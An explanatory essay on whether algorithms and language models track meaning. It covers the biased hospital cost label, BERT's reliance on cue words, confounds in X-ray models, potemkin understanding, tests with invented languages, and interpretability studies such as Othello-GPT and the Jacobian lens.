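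Many of the comparisons between people and algorithms are also unfair to one or the other. In a typical laboratory study, people recruited online read a short description of a defendant, containing the same facts that the algorithm receives, and earn money for accurate predictions. In Dressel and Farid (2018), amateurs did relatively well against COMPAS, a commercial tool. But they learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which judges do not, and people in studies without this feedback did considerably worse. Even without feedback, participants had an easier task than a judge, because the descriptions left out all the irrelevant material.

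Studies of real courts can be unfair to judges. A sentence may reflect what the offender deserves, or a wish to deter others, as well as the risk of another crime. If researchers treat every sentence as a prediction, a judge who imprisons someone because a cruel but isolated act deserves it will be scored as having made a bad forecast. Bail decisions are a fairer test because the law narrows the question the judge must answer. They are also unusual, because researchers can count missed court dates but have no agreed way to score a legal opinion or an award of damages. Most of the evidence that formulas do well therefore comes from decisions whose outcomes can be counted.

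### When cost stood in for health

A model learns to predict a *label*, the recorded quantity that counts as the right answer in its training data. Critics of the accuracy view object that a system can predict its label well even when the label doesn't match what the decision is about. The best evidence for this comes from American hospitals, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex health needs for extra nursing and appointments. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

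Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and, unusually, they could see both the algorithm's inputs and its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The label was the cost of each patient's care the following year.

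As a forecast of cost, the score worked about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital picked patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. With R for the score, C for later cost and I for the number of chronic illnesses,

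E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[I | R, Black] > E[I | R, White],

where E[C | R, Black] means the average cost for Black patients with score R. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

The two results fit together because less money is spent on a Black patient's care than on an equally ill White patient's. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport, time off work, or trust in doctors. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus observe, in a commentary reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that treatment people cannot get is by definition cheaper, so the algorithm had in effect learned to treat going without care as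 a sign of good health.

To estimate what this meant for the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Choosing cost was defensible because the programme was partly meant to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used cost in the same way. When the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, it confirmed them on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined cost with chronic illness. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86%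 on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%.

### Accuracy and the semantic gap

A defender of accuracy can fairly reply that the algorithm accurately predicted the wrong thing and that a better label largely fixed it. But someone first had to recognise that the programme was for sick people rather than expensive ones. Better prediction does not close this semantic gap on the designer's side, because even a perfect forecast of cost would have passed over Black patients who were ill and had received little care.

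Bail tools have a similar weakness. Many count a new arrest as a new crime, although arrests also depend on how many police officers a district has. Failure to appear in court is easier to record reliably, but it includes both defendants who mixed up the date and those who fled the country.

Accuracy is the right test for many decisions if people choose the label carefully, but it doesn't measure how much a person understands that the system misses. The hospital formula had an error of 9 and the doctor had an error of 10, even though she knew things that would have improved the formula. If she could record those things and the formula combined them with its other inputs, the error would fall to 7.

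A doctor's understanding of individual patients would not have helped much with the cost label either. The hospital asked doctors to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile but below the automatic cut-off, and Black patients still made up only 18.2% of the programme. A doctor looking at one patient's file would have seen a reasonable forecast of that patient's costs. Obermeyer and colleagues also used statistics to find the problem, by comparing the records of nearly 50,000 people.

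## Tests that separate meaning from surface pattern

The hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately but passed over sick people, which anyone looking only at its accuracy would have missed. Similarly, a correct answer from a language model doesn't settle whether the model grasps meaning, because both sides of that dispute can explain the answer.

A correct answer is evidence that a system tracks what a text is about only if a system using surface patterns would probably have got it wrong. Bayes' rule puts a number on this:

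odds that it tracks meaning, given a right answer = odds before × P(right | tracks meaning) / P(right | uses surface patterns).

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France. A system that knew what a capital is would almost certainly answer "Paris", but so would one that had only learned that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is". Since both systems are about equally likely to give that answer, it barely changes the odds that the chatbot knows what a capital is. Fluent prose is no better as evidence, since training on text rewards fluency directly. If a system using surface patterns had only one chance in ten of being right, a correct answer would raise those odds almost tenfold.

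A good test therefore needs a case where the meaning points to one answer and the surface pattern to another. The story about Jon's key becomes such a case if it then mentions a third container that he never touches. These cases are hard to design because designers can rule out only the patterns they have thought of.

### Arguments and the word "not"

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of short arguments. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible *warrants*, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". Only the first lets the reason support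 the claim.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT on this task 20 times. Its best run got 77% right, compared with an average of 80% for untrained people and 91% for trained people. Only one system in an earlier contest had scored above 60%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because nobody had given BERT the world knowledge that such questions seem to need.

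Niven and Kao found that the wording of the warrants could be used to predict some of the answers. In 64% of the questions, just one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. This rule was right only 52% of the time on the test questions, but "not" was one of many such cues. When they deleted the claims and the reasons, leaving BERT with two warrants and no argument to connect them to, its best run still got 71% of the questions right.

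They then made the cues useless by adding a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that it said Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and with the other warrant as the right answer. The two warrants are worded the same in both copies, so a rule based only on the warrants gives the same answer each time and is right once and wrong once. BERT, which had trained on questions with the original cues, fell to 53% in its best run and 50% on average, the same as chance.

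This is strong evidence that BERT had learned shortcuts. Niven and Kao went further and concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes the model they trained, but BERT had only 1,210 training questions, and the cues were probably the easiest thing to learn from them. The result is weak evidence of what a model could learn from more and better questions. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on reversed questions, it scored above chance, which they attributed to another set of cues. They may be right, but a critic who can always suggest another cue needs to say which result would count as success.

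The original questions are still in use. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the task among 46 tests of argument skills for models such as GPT-4.1, and cites the 2018 data as its source. Prompting a model without training it on the dataset gives it less chance to pick up the dataset's quirks. But the questions have been public for years and may be in the model's training text, so a high score would be hard to interpret.

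### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a study of neural networks trained to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai and Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals they had trained on. They could also identify the hospital system and department an X-ray came from with extremely high accuracy, and they adjusted their pneumonia predictions accordingly.

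Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 2 of 100 from another. A program that recognised the hospital and ignored the lungs could give every X-ray from the first hospital one score and every X-ray from the second a lower one. If someone picked one patient with pneumonia and one without at random, the program would rank them correctly about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, everyone would get the same score, so the figure would be 50%.

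Using the hospital as a clue can be reasonable, because a doctor in intensive care should expect more pneumonia than one who screens healthy people. It causes problems when the program is used somewhere with different patients, or when a doctor assumes the score reflects only the lungs and adjusts for the department a second time.

Chest X-rays can be taken from front to back or from back to front, and staff usually use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand. The view is therefore a clue to how sick the patient is. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) trained a model whose predictions did not depend on the view, and it did better than a standard model on X-rays from outside hospitals.

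Accuracy can fall sharply at a new site. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model for detecting COVID-19 in CT scans whose accuracy dropped from 87.68% to 56.16% on a separate dataset. A drop alone doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, since the new scans may be worse or come from different machines. Janizek and Erion's experiment is more informative because they named a suspected clue, removed the model's dependence on it, and found that the results improved.

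### Defining a concept and using it

Tests for current chatbots often come from exams for people. A student who can define a haiku correctly can usually also recognise one, so an examiner doesn't need to test her on hundreds of poems. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same inference works for a model, which could have learned the definition from the many texts containing it.

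They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have, including their mistaken ones. People tend to misunderstand in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, when it should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set S of such questions a *keystone*:

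if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

If a model's interpretation lies outside F, the model can answer every question in the keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. This is called *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

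To measure how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether an example fitted the concept, writing examples under set conditions, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for judging and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

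The 0.55 for judging is double the models' actual error rate of about 28%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. The post also halves the rates for writing and editing, to about 20%, although the caption to the original results mentions doubling only for judging.

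The critic's more serious complaint is that nobody measured how people would do. Students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them, and people who understand a concept still make slips. On a strict reading of the definition, one miscounted syllable would make someone's understanding of haiku a potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but examples don't provide a rate to compare with 28% or 40%. Even so, the critic guesses that people would do better than the models, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

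Some of the failures may also have a narrower cause, which is missing information about sound. Rhyme depends on how words sound, but a model trained on text mostly has their spelling. A deaf reader might likewise know exactly what a rhyme is and still misjudge one. Such errors are closer to the sensory gap than to the semantic one, though missing information about sound can hardly explain mistakes in game theory.

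A further experiment relied less on agreement about the right answers. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result fitted the concept. Across all the models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. But when models graded answers to questions they had written, o3-mini contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o did. Working through a problem first apparently improves some kinds of consistency but not others.

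### Languages that nobody speaks

The tests so far look for failures hidden by good scores. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* instead looks for success that surface patterns can't explain. It challenges a strong version of the parrot view, which holds that patterns such as which symbols occur together account for everything a model writes. The experimenters described rules for invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to use them, without showing any examples of correct output. They chose rules that would make correct answers look very different from ordinary text.

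They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without writing out its working first. The Llama model was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each of the five setups produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules, which fall into three families.

The story family checks whether models just repeat unusual material from the prompt. In the first condition, the models wrote a plain English story. In the second, the prompt also listed rare letter pairs, such as "vf" and "px", but still asked for a plain story. In the third, the prompt described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only echoed the prompt, the last two conditions should give similar results. For GPT-4o, the typical share of rare pairs was 0.2% in the second condition and 57% in the third. The figures were 0.6% and 71% for OLMo, and 2% and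 63% for Qwen with its working (after the experimenters had removed extra material such as repeated prompts). Llama barely used the pairs in either condition, and the difference could have been chance.

In the double-verb family, every clause had to include an extra, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw", as in "the dog chased melted-qw the ball". A second version of the rule also required the extra verb to be unrelated to the first. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related. All five models produced some double verbs, and each model's paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the second version. Some models also marked fewer verbs correctly under that version.

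The translation family comes closest to the ideal of a test in which form and meaning conflict. In one task, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language, but "-jx" marks it in the second, so a model that copies the ending will change the tense. The same task replaces "mother" and "grandfather" with expressions about who came before whom, and has about 15 requirements in all. Every model came closer to the answer key than random strings did, but copying parts of the prompt would do so too, because the correct translation keeps the name "Mary" and the verb roots.

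A harder task removed this advantage by requiring numbers and punctuation that did not appear in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical score was 0.65 for Qwen with its working, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally matched an answer key exactly. One exact match on a task like this is better evidence than many near misses, because it is hard to produce by accident.

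The experimenters searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and answers. They found only one, a loose paraphrase that appeared in unrelated material about embroidery files and email links. They could not search all the text the commercial models had learned from.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a preprint of initial results and the first of two planned parts, claims only an *existence proof*. Showing that some model sometimes gets beyond surface patterns is enough to refute the statement that models never can. The exact translations are good evidence that some model does, but they don't show how often models do so in ordinary use. The paper doesn't claim that models understand as people do or that they can reason.

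They also don't answer Searle, since all the rules concern the arrangement of symbols, and a model could follow them without any connection to real dogs or mothers. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a model relies only on which words usually come next, because the model had to use the content of the instructions to replace one past-tense ending with another.

### Puzzles with new rules

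Unlike tests that use an invented language, ARC-AGI gives the model no written instructions. The software engineer François Chollet started this series of tests in 2019. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The change might fill closed outlines with yellow or slide a shape until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing.

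Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one is little help with another. The rules rely on simple ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting, so specialist knowledge gives little advantage. This makes the tests a better check on memorisation than questions about facts. Shortcuts are still possible, because developers can write thousands of practice puzzles in the same style, and a model may learn which kinds of rule the puzzle-makers tend to choose.

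A model's score can also depend on how many attempts it gets, how long it may work, and whether additional software keeps notes for it. Anyone comparing this year's score with last year's, or a model's score with a person's, needs to check that these conditions were the same.

### What would settle the question

A decisive test would change meaning and surface separately. Niven and Kao reversed the meaning of a claim but left the warrants unchanged, so a system that follows the argument should change its answer. A tester could also reword a question without changing its meaning, in which case the answer should stay the same. The results are easier to interpret if a system gets credit only when it answers both members of a pair correctly. On Niven and Kao's reversed pairs, a rule based only on the warrants would then score zero, and random guessing would score 25%.

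Testers would need to write the questions after the models had finished training and keep them private, because published questions soon end up in training text. They should also say in advance which surface patterns they want to exclude and what result would change their minds.

None of these results shows how today's best models would do. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-4o and Llama, two of the models in the invented-language experiment, are from 2024, and all the models in the study of potemkin understanding came out before mid-2025. Qwen's success when it showed its working suggests that newer models might do better on the translations, but this would need to be tested. High scores on other tests are no substitute, since the Llama model that scored 0 on the harder translation had scored 79.5% on MMLU, a widely used exam covering academic subjects.

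The most obvious omission is human scores on these tests. Niven and Kao had human scores for their original questions but report none for the reversed ones, and neither of the two later studies tested people on its tasks. Few people could translate a sentence in their heads while following 17 unfamiliar requirements, and if most would fail, a model's failure is weak evidence about whether it grasped the instructions. A fair comparison would give people the same written rules, with no examples or feedback, a similar number of attempts, and scratch paper if the model can write out its working. Their mistakes would be as useful as their scores, since Mancoridis and colleagues' argument depends on models going wrong in ways that people don't.

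Even a very good test of this kind has limits. A model may represent a rule correctly but fail to produce the right symbols, and researchers can investigate this only by looking at its internal states. Predicting what will happen if someone acts on a sentence is also a different ability from keeping track of what the sentence means, and it needs tests of cause and effect.

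## What language models represent internally

A language model may reach a right answer through a shortcut or a wrong one by misapplying the right rule, so researchers look inside the model to see how it produced its answer. They can record every number it computes, change some of them and run the same question again, which nobody can do with a brain. They are looking for *internal representations*, which are states that track something and that the model uses to produce its output.

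Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review this research and argue that it makes it hard to maintain that models merely match word patterns. They define understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers. *Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways one thing can appear. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things into facts and, at its best, keeps up when the facts change. *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that produces them all. Anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness or a body will reject this definition, but each tier describes something researchers can look for.

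### Reading a state and changing it

For every piece of text it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. Researchers treat this list as a vector, x, like the rows of counts for coffee and tea but much longer. The simplest way to read it is *probing*. To find out whether a model registers that a text is about a politician, researchers run many texts through it, save the vectors, and train a small separate program, the probe, to sort them. A *linear probe* computes

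w · x + b

and answers "yes" if the result is positive. If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the vector (3, 1) scores 4, a yes, and the vector (1, 2) scores −1, a no. The weights w pick out a direction, and a vector scores higher the further it extends that way. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the model's states contain the information in a fairly simple form. The choice of texts matters, because if none of the others mention people, the probe may have learned to detect people, not politicians.

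Probing works only for things researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns its own very long list of directions, called *features*, and rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "cat". The method is disputed because people can misread what a feature responds to, and some features may be statistical artefacts.

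Both methods only read the model's internal state. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change that state, for example by adding more of the direction or replacing it with another, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the direction's name.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

For the first tier, Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active when text in different languages named the bridge or described it, as in "the colored bridge in SF", and when the model was shown pictures of it. This is hard to explain by surface patterns within text alone, because a photograph and an English phrase have no letters or words in common.

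Templeton and colleagues checked how specific the Golden Gate Bridge feature was, because a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also have responded to all those inputs. They found that it activated most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was in the input, though similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco might activate it weakly.

They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude normally answered that it had no physical form when asked, but with the feature amplified it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and cables. It also brought conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

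The feature can therefore affect what Claude writes, in a way that fits its name. This is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, where it never comes close to ten times its maximum. The evidence would be more convincing if a change of normal size led to a specific new answer that had been predicted in advance.

### The Othello board

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. One move can flip many discs, so a disc's original colour is a poor guide to its current one.

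The model received only moves such as "E3" and "D3", without the rules or the board, but almost every move it produced was legal. Li and colleagues had removed every game that began with one particular opening move from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games. The model still produced almost only legal moves in those games, so memorisation can't explain the result.

Linear probes did badly at reading the colour of each square from the model's states. More complex probes did well, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe may compute part of the answer itself. Nanda and colleagues then found that the linear probes had done badly because the model recorded squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were almost perfectly accurate.

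Both teams also changed a disc in the model's internal record of the board while leaving the list of moves as it was. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, which would not be expected of a model that relied on which moves tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a clear case of a model tracking a changing state of the world, though they point out that an Othello board is a tiny, closed world with no uncertainty.

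### Adding on a circle

The example for the third tier is an even smaller model, a one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues trained on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

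The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle, so that a becomes θₐ = 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and to add angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

It then gave each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). For 55 + 71 and c = 13, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. The network therefore did the calculation with five values of k at once and added the scores, and only the right answer scored highly on all five.

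When the researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages of training, they found that this method had formed gradually alongside the memorised answers. It replaced them because training also penalised large weights, and a compact method needs fewer of them than a table of sums. Learning from examples can therefore produce a rule, which answers the objection that networks only memorise. But the rule was about symbols, and the network did nothing else, so the result does not affect Searle's argument.

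### Words that the model has not written

A more recent study looked at full-sized chatbots. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change to a state in one layer would alter the model's final state, from which it chooses its words:

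J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t).

Here h(layer, t) is the state at one layer and one position t in the text, and t′ is t or any later position. The average covers a thousand texts, so it reflects a state's general effect rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying a state by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

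For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers gave the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Exchanging the animals took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the model identified the animal before the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction may merely contain a little of the answer "8". Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the exchange produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

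In another test, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced them with "long" and "longer", the model gave the Chinese word for "long". A model that linked Chinese words only to other Chinese words would not do this.

They also tested whether one representation could serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may not find the directions the model uses for them.

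The lens picks out a small part of what goes on in a model. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 6% to 7% of the variation in a model's full representation of a concept lay along directions the lens had identified. When they asked the model to think of an item and name it, swapping only this part of the item's representation for the matching part of another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%. So most of what a probe could read about a concept may have little to do with what the model says about it.

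Suppressing the most active of these directions left the model almost unable to answer questions with a hidden step, but barely affected its performance on multiple-choice exams or its judgements of whether a review was positive. Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but that claim is too sweeping. The model did much better at school mathematics when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

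All this research comes from the company that makes the models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces experts the company invited to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory of the brain that inspired the study. According to that theory, a person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available to its other processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the study was still changing while they discussed it with the team, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it does not replicate the findings. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI site Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, where outsiders can check the numbers. It also says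 that the findings do not show whether Claude has experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

### Good predictions from the wrong law

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later found the law of gravitation, which explains the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly.

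The researchers then trained the network a little further, on examples of the force on a planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had organised its knowledge around masses and distances should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fit the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they fitted formulas to the predictions of a comparison program that received the masses and distances directly, they got the correct law every time.

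This method avoids a weakness of probing, which finds whatever information is in a network. Vafa and colleagues instead tested what a network relies on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. They ran the same test with Othello. The networks gave legal moves about 90% of the time or more, but when they had to learn new tasks, they often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. For the transformer, training on millions of games gave no advantage over starting from scratch. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 without that training, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84.

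This is consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that a model used its record of the board to choose legal moves. The record may be good for little else. One network that had to reconstruct the whole board made mistakes, but the board it produced often allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure with planets to how the positions were fed into the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring points were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise. Their network then predicted well, and linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly,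 which suggests that it represented the orbit by its shape, as Kepler did. When they limited its input to the two most recent positions, probes could instead recover the force, which Newton used to explain orbits, almost perfectly.

The network with the longer input made better predictions, so training that rewards only prediction may favour the shallower account. Newton's account appeared only after people who knew what they were looking for restricted the input. Even that result is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues relied on probes. The force on a planet in their simulation depends only on its position, so a probe may recover the force from a network that represents the position, even if the network never uses the force. They did not test whether their network could learn new tasks more easily, as Vafa and colleagues would have done.

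### Rules and shortcuts together

The networks in both planetary studies were small and trained only on coordinates, so they provide little evidence about how a chatbot handles physics. But chatbots also mix methods of very different quality. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92 and others that work out its last digits, and together they give 95. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route starts from "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely as answers, while another starts from his name and makes basketball more likely.

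Othello-GPT uses what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of rules. Some apply only to particular squares, and others favour moves to the edge late in the game simply because they are common then. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the model's record of the board seemed to matter less in the last few moves, perhaps because shortcuts were good enough by then.

A model that has learned a sound rule may still rely on a shortcut. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises sound absurd. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

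Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered only for a few particular inputs. The model got worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This is good evidence that the model contains both memorised material and more general methods, and that researchers can partly separate them. It also means that a long run of correct answers isn't enough to tell which kind of method produced them.

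### Readable, used and about something

The main objection to this research is that researchers can read information out of a model that the model itself may not represent. For example, an expert can find jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation, but no variable in the program stands for a jet stream, and we would not say that the program understands them.

Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which information that could be read from a model's layers did not affect its output. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in its middle layers whatever the task was. When they replaced this internal "Spanish" with "French", Claude named French as the language of the passage, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe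 would have detected "Spanish" in every task, so the researchers needed the replacement to learn which tasks depended on it.

Interventions can therefore show that a model uses an internal state, at least for a given task, but they are less helpful for determining what that state represents. Othello-GPT's internal state matches the board, but the moves alone determine the board position, so the state could equally be described as a summary of the text. The findings of Vafa and colleagues suggest a third description, that the state mainly tracks which moves can come next. All three descriptions are consistent with the finding that changing the state changes the moves the model predicts.

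Beckmann and Queloz reply that a state represents something if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and this explains why the model succeeds. They add the argument from "The Vector Grounding Problem" that training gives states a function, so a state can be wrong. On that view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was wrong when it led Claude to describe itself as a bridge. Searle could accept every experiment and reply that the researchers had found more symbols inside the model.

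### What would settle it

Experiments could settle whether a model uses its internal representations. Before changing a model's internal states, researchers would specify what each state represents, which answers should change and which should not. They would make changes of a size that occurs in normal operation and compare them with equally large changes in other directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did in some of their tests. They would also need to test everyday requests, because striking examples do not show how often a model relies on its better methods. Outside researchers would have to repeat the work on models with public weights.

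Researchers could combine the two approaches in a further test. They would use intervention to find an internal state, teach the model a new task that depends on what that state appears to represent, and check whether the state helps the model learn the task faster. If it did, the state would be much less likely to be a record of legal moves, or of whatever else the original training rewarded. The result would apply only to the ability tested. Freire and colleagues also treat each capacity as a separate question, and a model that keeps track of a game board may have no comparable record of a patient's condition.

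What a model's internal state represents depends partly on which theory of meaning is right. Experiments can help people who think a state's meaning depends partly on whether it helps a system succeed in the world. They could compare a model that has only read about cups with a robot that has learned to pick them up, and test whether the robot's states for cups support new tasks that the model's do not. People who side with Searle would have to say whether any result could change their minds.

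## Whether AI systems grasp causes and consequences

A model may keep an accurate record of a patient's condition and still be wrong about what will happen if the hospital sends her home. Hospital records show what happened to the patients doctors chose to send home, and she may not be like them. People disagree about whether a system that learns from such records, or from text, can infer the effects of an action from what usually occurs together.

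### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier.

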